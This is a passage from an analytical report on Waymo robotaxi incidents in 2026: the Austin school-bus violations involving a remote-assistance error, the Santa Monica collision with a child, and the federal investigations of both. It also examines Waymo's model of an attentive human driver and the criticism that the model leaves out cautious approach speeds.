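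### A human answer as a safeguard

In a letter dated 17 February, Waymo described its remote assistance to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had questioned seven companies about their remote workers (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo wrote that a car requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and called this "a helpful safety redundancy". An agent usually answers within seconds, but the car has often resolved the matter by then, and it can reject the agent's advice.

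Redundancy protects against an error only if one part of the system can catch the other's mistake. In Waymo's example of a car overriding an agent, the agent suggested a route, and the car delayed taking it because its sensors had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The car could check the suggested movement against its sensor data.

The question on 12 January was different because the car's software had not determined whether the vehicle in front was a school bus with its signals on. The sensors could confirm that the lane was clear, but a clear lane does not make it legal to pass a school bus. To reject the "No", the system would have needed a sufficiently confident reading of the lights and stop arms, which would have made the question less necessary.

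The prompt's wording made the error harder to catch because it asked for one answer to two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who answers "No" may have mistaken the bus for another kind of vehicle, or recognised it and missed the lights. The NTSB has not said which happened or what the agent could see. If the agent was looking at images from the car's cameras, a poor view would have affected both the software and the agent.

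The wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept the car waiting a little longer. A system designed around this difference could require stronger evidence before moving than before waiting, for example by asking a second agent or by keeping the car stopped for as long as its sensors detected anything like a stop arm. There is no public information on whether Waymo's system had any such threshold on 12 January.

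*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, used the incident to question their shared assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair in this case, because the car acted on bad advice when it could have stayed where it was. The report also raised the possibility that the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems strong. The agent was in Michigan, and the workers whom Waymo allows to hold a foreign licence are in the Philippines. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, which would matter little here because the bus had been stopped long enough for several cars to pass it.

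Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. By that standard, the fact that Waymo's system was formally in control throughout makes little difference to a child at the kerb. The company chose to involve a person in the decision, so that person's mistakes count towards the system's error rate.

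### What Waymo changed in remote assistance

Waymo has not announced any change to remote assistance in response to the 12 January incident. The letter to Markey, written after the incident and two weeks before the NTSB described it publicly, lists only the company's existing arrangements. Agents must pass a certification test for each type of request and recertify every six months. Waymo measures their correctness and handling time, and team leads coach them monthly. A mistake brings "instant decertification", and the agent must complete remedial training before returning to live work. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice.

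If Waymo applied its rule, the agent in Novi stopped answering live requests until retrained. That deals with only one worker, but any agent can misread a picture, and a company that handles a very large number of requests should expect some wrong answers however well it trains its staff. Measuring handling time may add to the risk by rewarding speed, although Waymo also measures correctness.

It would be more useful to know whether a single "No" can still release a car that has stopped for a possible school bus. Waymo declined to give Markey its incident logs, operating manuals or the frequency of requests, calling them confidential business information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often agents answer questions about school buses, how often they are wrong, or whether remote assistance contributed to any of the other Austin violations.

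### Outside explanations

Waymo explained some of the violations in its recall, and the NTSB described one more. For the rest, outside experts have had to infer the causes from videos and company statements. Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, offered the most detailed explanation, but presented it as a topic for discussion rather than a finding about the cause.

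Koopman's argument starts from the fact that a stop sign can have several meanings. At a junction, it means stop, check that the way is clear and go. On the side of a school bus, it means stop and stay there. In a crossing guard's hand, it has another meaning. Cars encounter junction signs much more often than the others, so software that learns to drive from examples may learn the junction rule well and apply it where it does not belong. This would fit Hafezizadeh's remark that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign.

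Koopman connected this to a possible move by Waymo towards end-to-end machine learning. In an end-to-end system, a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, replacing separate components for recognising objects, predicting movements and choosing what to do. Koopman expects such systems to drive better in ordinary conditions but to be harder to correct in unusual ones, because engineers have to retrain the model, often with more examples, and check that nothing else has got worse, rather than rewrite one rule. Koopman thinks Waymo's collection of extra school-bus data might be a sign of this difficulty.

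The recall report is a reason for caution about the stop-sign explanation. It describes a prediction method, a rule about priority vehicles and a change in the order of priorities, which sounds like software with distinguishable parts. The report does not rule out the explanation, because Waymo could still be using learned models inside those parts and to recognise buses. But one would also expect the recalled fault to make cars stop and then drive on, and the videos of cars doing so cannot alone show which was the cause. Neither explanation accounts for 12 January, when the car waited until it received an answer.

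Koopman's argument about testing does not depend on how the software works. If Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for years, the company either failed to notice or failed to act until the public complained. If the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, it got through Waymo's pre-release checks. The company's 100 million miles of experience would then also be less reassuring, because its cars drove most of them with earlier software versions. In its recall report, Waymo blames the August release, which points mainly to the second possibility.

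### The NTSB investigation

The NTSB opened its investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January. It said it would "examine the interaction between Waymo vehicles and school buses" stopped for students, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. Investigators planned to travel to Austin. Waymo and Austin ISD are parties to the case and supply investigators with information and expertise.

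Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, welcomed the investigation as a chance to give the NTSB "transparent insights into our safety-first approach". He pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and said that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. He said the company was confident that its safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers". About a week earlier, Waymo's statement to reporters had said only that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers. Koopman had remarked of that wording that a company can invest in a result without having achieved it. Peña did not publish figures to support the stronger claim.

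Some reports treated the NTSB's first account of the 12 January violation, released on 3 March, as a final finding. School Bus Fleet's headline said the agency had determined that human error led to the violation, although the article said the NTSB had yet to determine the probable cause. The agent had answered a question about what kind of vehicle the bus was and whether its signals were on, and the system then decided to drive. The Texas Tribune wrote instead that the agent had incorrectly told the car it could pass the bus.

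If the agent's mistake was the whole cause, better training might be enough. If the NTSB finds that the car should have recognised the signals without help, or should not have moved because of one answer from the agent, Waymo would have to change the software. The agency may well name several causes, and it intends to issue recommendations to prevent similar incidents. If it keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the final report between early 2027 and early 2028.

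Austin ISD reported the 25 March violation, and the NTSB added it to its existing investigation, according to Newsradio KLBJ's *NTSB Looking Into Another Report of Waymo Taxi Illegally Passing AISD Bus*. Waymo said it cared deeply about road safety and would keep working with the district and the agency, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The company did not explain why the car had passed the bus more than four months after the fleet received software meant to prevent this.

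## 23 January 2026: the collision with a child in Santa Monica

A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles, on the same Friday that the NTSB opened its school-bus investigation in Austin. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March. It is preliminary, but it is stronger evidence than the news reports from January because investigators had video from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras.

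### On 24th Street

The car, a 2024 Jaguar I-Pace, had nobody inside. It had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

Five vehicles were queuing in the southbound lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street, and the girl was in the last of them. The NTSB describes what followed:

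1. The girl got out through the right rear door, on the far side from the Waymo car's lane.
2. She moved towards the front of her own car and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV, waiting ahead.
3. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight.
4. She fell. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately.
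5. She walked to the kerb on the east side of the street.
6. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb, north of the crash site. It stayed there until the police arrived.

The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The Waymo car was passing the queue from front to back, so the Suburban stood between the car and the gap and probably hid the girl until she was almost in the car's lane. She came from the car's left and was hit by the right side of its front, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had reached her a fraction of a second later, it would probably have missed her, so a small difference in its speed before she appeared could have changed the outcome.

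Eleven days earlier, a remote assistance agent in Novi had also given the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. In Santa Monica, the only remote assistance the NTSB mentions came after the impact, so the evidence so far suggests that the software alone decided how to approach the queue.

### Where the accounts differ

Many reports in January said that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The document that opened NHTSA's investigation uses the same phrase and also mentions several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes the description to what Waymo told the agency.

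Waymo publicly described the vehicle only as "a tall SUV" in its blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, which Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) misquoted as "double-parked SUV". Waymo's formal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which fits a queue. The NTSB had the video, so its version is better supported. Other vehicles may have been double-parked in the area.

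The difference affects what a careful driver might have expected. People often get out of a double-parked car, while passengers queuing at a stop sign usually stay inside. But outside a school at drop-off time, a driver stuck in a queue may well let a child out early. The girl's appearance was therefore not much harder to foresee if the cars were queuing, as the NTSB says, than if they were double-parked.

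Reports also disagree about the time of the collision. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* and FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* put it at about 7:40 a.m., a time that *Feds Probe Waymo Collision with Child* (Casuso, 2026) attributed to police officials. But according to a police statement quoted by WHMI (2026), officers responded at about 8:31. This fits the 8:28 in Waymo's crash report and the "about 8:30" in the NTSB's account, so 7:40 is almost certainly a mistake.

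The same police statement called the crash a "non-injury collision". Firefighters had examined the girl with a parent present, and nobody had reported an injury. FOX 2 Detroit wrote that the child was "unharmed", and mistakenly called her a boy. But Waymo's crash report lists minor injuries without a hospital stay, and the NTSB says the girl reported minor injuries. Pain or bruising can take time to appear, so the police may have correctly described what people knew at the scene. Neither federal agency has said what the injuries were.

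Waymo wrote that the girl "stood up immediately" and walked to the sidewalk. The NTSB says that she fell and then walked to the kerb. The two accounts can both be true. Waymo implied that she had been down but did not mention the fall, and the NTSB does not say how quickly she got up.

Accounts also differ on who called 911. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, a Los Angeles Times story by Petrow-Cohen and Hernandez, said that witnesses called. Waymo said that it called, which the NTSB confirms, and bystanders may have called too.

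### The car's speed and the speed limit

Waymo's blog post and the NTSB's account both give the approach speed as 17 mph. The NTSB does not say how it obtained the number. Waymo is a party to the investigation, so both figures may come from the same source.

Waymo is the only source for the speed at impact, which it gave as "under 6 mph" in the blog post and as 6 mph in the crash report. The NTSB's observation that the car stopped almost immediately gives this some support, because a car braking hard on a dry road needs only about two feet to stop from 6 mph. But it needs only about four feet to stop from 10 mph, which a person watching the video might also describe as almost immediate. Waymo also said its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. The NTSB has confirmed that the car braked, but has not said when the system detected her or how hard the car braked.

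The car approached at 17 mph, which was within the speed limit at the point of impact. One stretch of 24th Street by the school has a 15 mph limit, but according to the NTSB, the collision happened about 40 feet north of the end of that stretch, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit.

This answers part of a criticism that Jonah Bliss, co-founder of the Urban Autonomy Summit, made before the NTSB published the location. Bliss told FOX 2 Detroit that a Santa Monica ordinance limits drivers to 15 mph in school zones when children are present, which raised the question of why the car was going faster. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, accounted for the 40 feet and still thought the car had probably been over the limit moments before.

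That is possible, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But this car had just come out of a turn and may have been speeding up. If it began to brake 10 to 15 feet before the impact, it had at least 25 feet after the 15 mph stretch to speed up from 15 to 17 mph, which would have required only gentle acceleration. Settling this would require a record of the car's speed from the turn onwards.

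### What Waymo disclosed

In its blog post, Waymo described its same-day contact with NHTSA as voluntary. That may be right, but the agency's five-day rule required the written report that Waymo filed on 28 January.

Waymo released its public statement on the same day, according to Axios. By then NHTSA had told the company that it intended to investigate. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that the agency disclosed the investigation on Thursday 29 January. Waymo therefore published its account before the agency's disclosure.

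In its post, Waymo gave the two speeds, described the braking and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It concluded that the event "demonstrates the critical value of our safety systems". The post does not mention any injury. It also leaves out the school, the drop-off hour, the other children and the crossing guard, the circumstances that led NHTSA to ask whether the car had been careful enough.

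Waymo did not publish footage with the statement. The Robot Report noted that the company's claim about human drivers was hard to verify without a video. The school's camera and the car's cameras had recorded the collision, and investigators had access to both recordings by March.

### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, PE26001, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, the same number as the school-bus recall. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to an elementary school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians.

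This is mainly a question about conflict avoidance, or driving so that an emergency does not arise. Waymo's blog post is about collision avoidance, or responding once an emergency has begun. A car could brake as well as physically possible and still have approached the queue too fast, even within the speed limit, because a legal speed may be too high beside a line of cars that children are getting out of.

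Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, defended the car's speed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Riggs said that Waymo cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster collision would have been "a lot more severe". The point about severity is hard to dispute, but Riggs was comparing the car with drivers who speed, while NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the situation.

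The police said that the girl had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Where she crossed may matter for legal responsibility, but it matters less to a defect investigation, because drivers are supposed to take care near schools partly in case children cross in the wrong places. In its crash report, Waymo listed the car as within its operational design domain, meaning that the company had intended its system to handle this street under these conditions.

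NHTSA is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, especially at drop-off and pick-up times, and whether they obey posted speed limits. If the Jaguar drove as Waymo designed it to and that was not cautious enough, every car with the same system would share the problem.

In a later information request, whose questions Waymo reproduced in its reply, the agency asked how Waymo identifies and maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in each, and whether its cars treat the zones differently from place to place. It also asked how the cars recognise children and groups of children. A system could identify a nearby school from its map or from road signs and still make no allowance for a crowd of pupils on the pavement.

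NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone and how many times it had picked up or dropped off a passenger in one. The drop-off count is relevant to where Waymo chooses to let passengers out, a decision it makes before any braking is necessary. The car in Santa Monica was on 24th Street at that moment because it had just dropped someone off at the school. Waymo could drop passengers off a block or two away during the busiest minutes, though this would be less convenient for them and perhaps less safe for any who then had to cross a road.

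NHTSA requested the same kind of video and renderings as in the school-bus case, along with the car's speed from 30 seconds before contact. These records would probably cover the turn from Pearl Street, and so show whether the car exceeded 15 mph on the first stretch. They could also show whether, before the girl appeared, the software had allowed for someone stepping out of the queue. NHTSA also asked about relevant design changes over the previous three years, any planned for the next 120 days, and whether Waymo had taken cars off the road or restricted them after an incident.

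### After the impact

The evaluation also covers what the car did after it hit the girl. NHTSA has not alleged that the car did anything wrong at this stage, and the NTSB's account describes a prompt stop and a call for help. Two incidents from late 2025 show how a car's response after a collision can go wrong. In October a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. Petrow-Cohen and Hernandez wrote that video showed the cat under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away, while a woman crouched beside it trying to coax the cat out.

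The opposite problem arose in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November. A Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted one side of it, according to a federal incident report cited by KQED. Waymo said that the passenger had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph and tried to leave before it had stopped. A car that has hit someone therefore has to detect where the person is, because neither always staying still nor always clearing the road is safe.

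The car stopped and moved only later, with directions from the agent in Novi. The NTSB does not say how long it waited. Waymo left the agent out of its public account, writing that the car "remained stopped, moved to the side of the road". The girl had walked to the east kerb, the side where a northbound car would normally pull over. NHTSA will presumably want to know what the agent could see before the car moved again, and whether anyone had confirmed that the way was clear.

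### The investigations since March

The NTSB's investigation of the collision, HWY26FH008, is separate from its Austin case. The parties to the Santa Monica investigation are Waymo and the Santa Monica police, whose own review was still open in March, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED that it and the Highway Patrol had also met with Waymo and reviewed the crash.

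As of March, the NTSB had neither cleared nor faulted the car's driving. In its account, the agency describes the sequence of events and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. Newton reported in Santa Monica Next that the NTSB had concluded that the car "did not behave recklessly", had found no evidence of speeding, and had said that the system "responded within its programmed capabilities". None of these statements is in the NTSB's account.

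In September 2026 the NTSB's page still showed the preliminary text of 3 March and gave no probable cause. The final report will probably be published in the same period as the one on Austin. NHTSA's eight-month target for completing a preliminary evaluation passed on 28 September, and the agency does not appear to have announced an outcome.

NHTSA also asked Waymo to list any lawsuits and legal claims related to the incident. Some coverage of the collision also mentions a separate court dispute between Santa Monica and Waymo, which began in December 2025 and concerns overnight operations at two of the company's charging stations.

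## Whether a careful human driver would have hit the child

Waymo claimed that a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's faster reaction made the impact much less severe.

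The phrase "in this same situation" limits the claim to a driver who is already passing the queue at 17 mph, the speed of Waymo's car, when the girl appears. Waymo did not estimate what would have happened if a person had driven up 24th Street from the corner and chosen their own speed. A driver's care and attention affect how fast the car is going when braking becomes necessary, as well as how soon the driver brakes.

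### How Waymo models a human response

Waymo said the 14 mph figure came from "our peer-reviewed model" but did not name the model. The description fits NIEON, Waymo's model of a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers, is the main public account of NIEON. It compares the model with Waymo's software in simulated crashes and describes NIEON as a consistently attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population". Waymo's benchmark is therefore more attentive than the average person, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

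The researchers simulate the human response in several steps:

1. They mark when the scene starts to contradict what the driver would have expected, and when the evidence for a conflict is complete. The clock starts at the first of these moments.
2. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real driving, predicts a response time from the interval between the two moments. A sudden surprise gives a short response time and a gradual one gives a longer time.
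3. The simulated driver brakes with increasing force, at 30 m/s³, up to a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s², or about 0.85 g. Reaching the maximum takes a little over a quarter of a second.
4. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. They exclude swerves that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

Measuring response time from the moment of surprise avoids a weakness of older methods. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a blog post that accompanied the 2022 research, explains that a fixed response time makes people look too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. But someone must decide when the surprise began, and *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) acknowledges that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure.

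A child coming out from behind an SUV is a clearer case than most, but the driver's expectations still matter. Someone who has just seen children getting out of cars may be less surprised by another child and may already have a foot over the brake. The researchers' definition of NIEON specifies where the driver is looking and that the driver is not sleepy or intoxicated, but it does not include being ready for a child to appear.

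Waymo's blog post about Santa Monica does not give the starting point of the response time, its length or the manoeuvre used to calculate the 14 mph impact speed. The general method was peer reviewed before the collision, so the review could not have covered those choices. The model also uses one best estimate of the response time, so it produces a single impact speed, whereas real attentive drivers would have produced a range.

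### What the model leaves out

The NIEON model covers only collision avoidance. Scanlon and colleagues count keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions" (places where something blocks the view) as conflict avoidance, which the model leaves out. The simulated human has the same speed and position as the automated car until the emergency begins, and so inherits any caution or carelessness in Waymo's approach.

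The researchers chose this arrangement to isolate how well each driver reacts, and they state that the results do not measure how well Waymo's cars stay out of conflicts. One of their simulations shows how much the inherited speed can matter. In a crash involving a left-turning vehicle, the original human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. NIEON, the model of an ideal attentive driver, started at Waymo's speed, which was the limit, and could not slow below the original impact speed in time. The simulated crash therefore carried a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real one.

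The study as a whole also suggests that Waymo's software prevents most collisions by avoiding conflicts before they require an emergency manoeuvre. It simulated fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona. In 36 simulations, the software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected action and had some chance of avoiding the crash. The software avoided 20 of these crashes without any emergency manoeuvre. The study compared it with the NIEON driver only in the other 16, where the software prevented 12 collisions and the NIEON driver prevented 10.

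Every collision that either driver failed to avoid involved one vehicle turning left across the other's path. Both drivers avoided every collision with a pedestrian. These results support the general claim that Waymo's software reacts faster than an attentive person, but they do not test the model in a case where a pedestrian was hit.

SAE International published the paper in April 2026, three months after the Santa Monica collision. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) report the same 16 conflicts and the same results, so the new version adds no validation. An outside survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), calls NIEON a pioneering model because it includes steering as well as braking. That assesses the model's design, but no independent group appears to have tested whether NIEON predicts how people react to a child emerging from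 behind a vehicle.

### A stopping-distance example

A simple calculation illustrates how much the result depends on reaction time and how much on approach speed, though it does not reconstruct the collision. It assumes that both drivers brake at a constant 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance needed to slow from one speed to another is the difference between the squares of the two speeds, divided by twice the deceleration.

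Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The Waymo would therefore have begun braking about 2 metres before the human driver would have, which is 0.27 seconds earlier at 17 mph. The difference is about 0.25 seconds if both drivers' braking force builds up gradually, as it does in NIEON.

The claimed 8 mph advantage thus comes down to roughly a quarter of a second, which is a believable difference between a computer and a person. But if an attentive driver could have noticed the girl a quarter of a second before the moment Waymo used as its starting point, the advantage would almost disappear.

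Varying the approach speed requires an assumption about how long the Waymo took to start braking after the girl appeared. If it took 0.2 seconds, it would have been about 4.7 metres from the point of impact when she appeared, and the human driver would have started braking after 0.47 seconds. The table keeps that distance and both delays fixed and changes only the approach speed.

| Approach speed | Braking after 0.2 seconds (Waymo) | Braking after 0.47 seconds (human) |
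|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Needs 4.2 m and stops in time | Hits at about 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Needs 3.3 m and stops in time | Hits at about 3 mph |
| 12 mph | Needs 2.9 m and stops in time | Needs 4.3 m and stops in time |

On these assumptions, the Waymo would have stopped short of the girl if it had been going 2 mph slower. A human driving at 15 mph would have hit her harder than the Waymo did. Below about 13.5 mph, the human would have hit her less hard than the Waymo did, and below about 12.8 mph would not have hit her at all. Driving slightly slower than the Waymo would therefore not have made up for a human's slower reaction, but driving 5 mph slower would have.

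The Waymo's 0.2-second delay is a guess, but the main results do not depend on it. The Waymo slowed to 6 mph before reaching the girl, so a longer delay would mean that she came into view farther away. A Waymo at 15 mph stops in time whatever the delay, and the human at 12 mph does too unless the Waymo's delay was almost zero.

The delay matters more for judging whether the 14 mph estimate is fair to human drivers. In the example, a car that never brakes reaches the girl after 0.62 seconds, so a driver who took longer than that to respond would hit her at 17 mph. A response in 0.47 seconds is fast compared with the roughly one second that simulated drivers took in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), when a car they were following closely suddenly braked. The situations differ, and the girl may have been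 visible for longer than the example assumes. Still, Waymo's estimate may be generous to the human, and many attentive people driving at 17 mph might have hit her at more than 14 mph.

A more serious limitation is that the table doesn't account for the girl's movement. The front right of the car struck her after she had crossed most of its width. A driver who braked later would have reached her about 0.2 seconds sooner, when she had run roughly half a metre less, and would have hit her more squarely. A car that had driven more slowly since the corner would have been farther back when she ran out, so it would have had more room to stop, and she might have crossed before it arrived. The table leaves out this benefit of driving slowly. It also assumes that a human driver would have seen her at the same moment as the car's sensors, which may have had a better view around the SUV.

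### Koopman's argument for a different test

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objected that Waymo had answered the wrong question. The argument runs as follows:

1. A street beside an elementary school at drop-off time is visibly risky, especially with children, a crossing guard and stopped vehicles around.
2. A careful and competent driver responds to such signs before any particular child appears, by slowing down or by choosing another route.
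3. Such a driver would probably not have needed an emergency stop.
4. A model that begins when the child becomes visible gives the human driver the robot's approach, and so leaves out this earlier caution.
5. The model therefore cannot show that a careful human would have hit the child.

Koopman said that a child stepping out from among stopped vehicles is an ordinary event at school dropoff. Koopman thinks Waymo's statement that the girl appeared "suddenly" adds little, because anyone coming out from behind an SUV appears suddenly. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman also pointed out that quick reactions are not the same as safe driving, since young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

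Waymo's own researchers support the point about the model, writing in 2022 that it measures only collision avoidance. NHTSA also listed the signs of risk when it opened its investigation. Koopman relied on the early report of double-parked vehicles, but the queue the NTSB later described makes little difference to this point.

The argument is weaker on what a careful driver would have done. Koopman does not name a speed, and the example above suggests that the outcome depends on it. A driver who slowed to 15 mph would probably still have hit the girl. Koopman's argument holds only if a careful driver would have slowed to 12 or 13 mph beside the queue, which is plausible outside a school but hard to establish without knowing how people drive there.

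Taking another route was also less realistic than slowing down, because the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school, as a parent might have done. Moving the drop-off point would have been the company's decision, not that of a careful driver already on 24th Street.

Koopman also assumed that the car had made no allowance for the school, reasoning that Waymo would have told the most favourable story it could and had not mentioned slowing down for the surroundings. The suspicion is reasonable, but this omission is weak evidence of what the car's software did.

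### Replies in Waymo's favour

The car was already travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, according to the NTSB. If the software chose that speed because of the school or the queue, it showed some of the caution Koopman asked for. But the car had turned a corner moments before and may simply not have finished accelerating, in which case the low speed was not a sign of caution. The speed alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

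A speed limit is also only a maximum, and children getting out of a line of cars were a risk beyond the 15 mph stretch too. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, by an urban-planning blogger who visited the school, argues that cars should creep past at drop-off time. The article wrongly places the collision in the 15 mph stretch, but its argument does not depend on the legal limit.

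Billy Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor who defended the car's speed to KQED, compared the car with people who speed in school zones. If many drivers pass Grant Elementary at 20 or 25 mph, replacing one of them with a Waymo probably makes the street safer. In the worked example, a human at 20 mph would hit the girl at about 19 mph, and one at 25 mph would reach her before starting to brake. His comparison is a good reply to anyone who says the girl would have been safer with a typical driver.

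Pointing to drivers who speed does not answer Koopman, whose standard is a careful driver. Waymo cannot easily use that defense of the car's approach either, because it compared its car with a driver who is always attentive, which already excludes distracted drivers. The College Towns article also gives some reason to doubt that high speeds are common near the school. Its author found the stop signs there so close together that even reaching 20 mph was difficult.

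Another reply is that knowing a child came out of the queue makes the gap between the two cars look like an obvious danger. A driver passing the same queue would have seen several gaps and had no particular reason to expect a child in any of them, since drivers pass queues every day without anyone stepping out. Requiring drivers to be able to stop for a person hidden in any gap would slow traffic to close to walking pace on many city streets.

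The risk of hindsight bias is a good reason not to treat the collision itself as proof of carelessness. It is a weaker objection to a judgement based on what was apparent beforehand, which included the school, the time of day and the children. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 mph takes only five or six seconds longer. Given how badly a car can injure a child, that delay is worthwhile even if a child is unlikely to run out.

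### Models that include caution

A little over two years before the collision, Waymo researchers and academics had modelled a driver in almost the same situation. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car approaching a large stopped vehicle, shown double-parked in the paper's diagram, that might be hiding a pedestrian. The simulated driver repeatedly compares possible plans for the next four seconds and gives each a score with two parts. One part measures how well the plan meets the driver's preferences, such as keeping near the speed limit, braking gently and avoiding a conflict. The other measures how much the driver expects to learn from it, for example by getting a better view.

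The simulated driver started at 10 m/s, or about 22 mph. When the researchers set its belief that a pedestrian was hidden to 20%, the driver slowed down and sped up again only after seeing that nobody was there. When it could also move sideways, it shifted away from the stopped vehicle and got a clear view about a second earlier. When they set the belief to zero, it drove past without slowing, although the actual chance was still 20%. The researchers compared this false certainty with the behaviour of novices who have not yet learned how often pedestrians are hidden.

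The simulations turn the disagreement over hindsight into two more precise questions: how likely should a careful driver have thought it that someone would step out, given only what was visible, and how much delay did that likelihood justify? Engström and colleagues chose the 20% for their demonstration, and it is far too high for any single gap in a queue. They also warn that too much caution can be dangerous, because other road users may not expect it. Their work shows that Waymo's researchers regarded slowing for a possible hidden pedestrian as normal human driving and could model it, though it does not give a correct speed for 24th Street.

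Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON in June, five months after the collision. Waymo developed ReD (for "Reference Driver") with Delft University of Technology and describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent human driver, which is close to the standard Koopman had asked for. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates risks and so avoids entering a conflict, as well as one who reacts to an emergency. Waymo did not apply the model to the Santa Monica collision in its announcement.

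The published tests of the research behind ReD mostly cover how drivers react to a hazard. Schumann and colleagues compared their model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two and used the same settings for the junction. The model reproduced many features of human behaviour, including the tendency to crash when an oncoming car's path was hard to predict. None of the tests involved a pedestrian or someone hidden from view. A ReD estimate for Santa Monica would address the right question, but the model's predictions about hidden children would still need to be checked against real drivers.

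### What would settle the matter

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now leads a robotics centre at George Mason University, called on Waymo to release its video. She told Axios that it would provide more context, including what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the SUV. If her head or an opening car door was visible earlier, an attentive driver might have reacted before the point from which Waymo measured reaction time. The video would also show whether other children were getting out of cars in the queue, which would have made the risk easier to see at the time.

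The car's own records, some of which NHTSA has requested, could show why it was doing 17 mph. The most useful records would be its target speed and any adjustment the software had made for the school or for people hidden in the queue. If the car was still accelerating towards 25 mph, Koopman's criticism would be largely right. If the software was keeping the speed down because of the children, the dispute would be about whether the car had slowed enough. Simulating the same software driving past the same queue, with and without the school and the children, would help show which was the case.

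To check the 14 mph figure, outsiders would need Waymo's assumed starting moment, response time and braking, along with the results for a range of attentive drivers. Waymo has released the research code behind ReD for non-commercial use, so academics could attempt their own calculation if they had the positions and speeds of everyone involved.

Measuring how fast real drivers pass a queue outside Grant Elementary at drop-off time would be just as useful, if researchers left out those who were speeding or looking at a phone. If most of the remaining drivers slow to 12 mph or less, a careful human would probably have avoided the girl, but if most pass at 15 mph or more, a careful human would probably have hit her harder than the Waymo did.

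## How Waymo compares with human drivers, around school buses and overall

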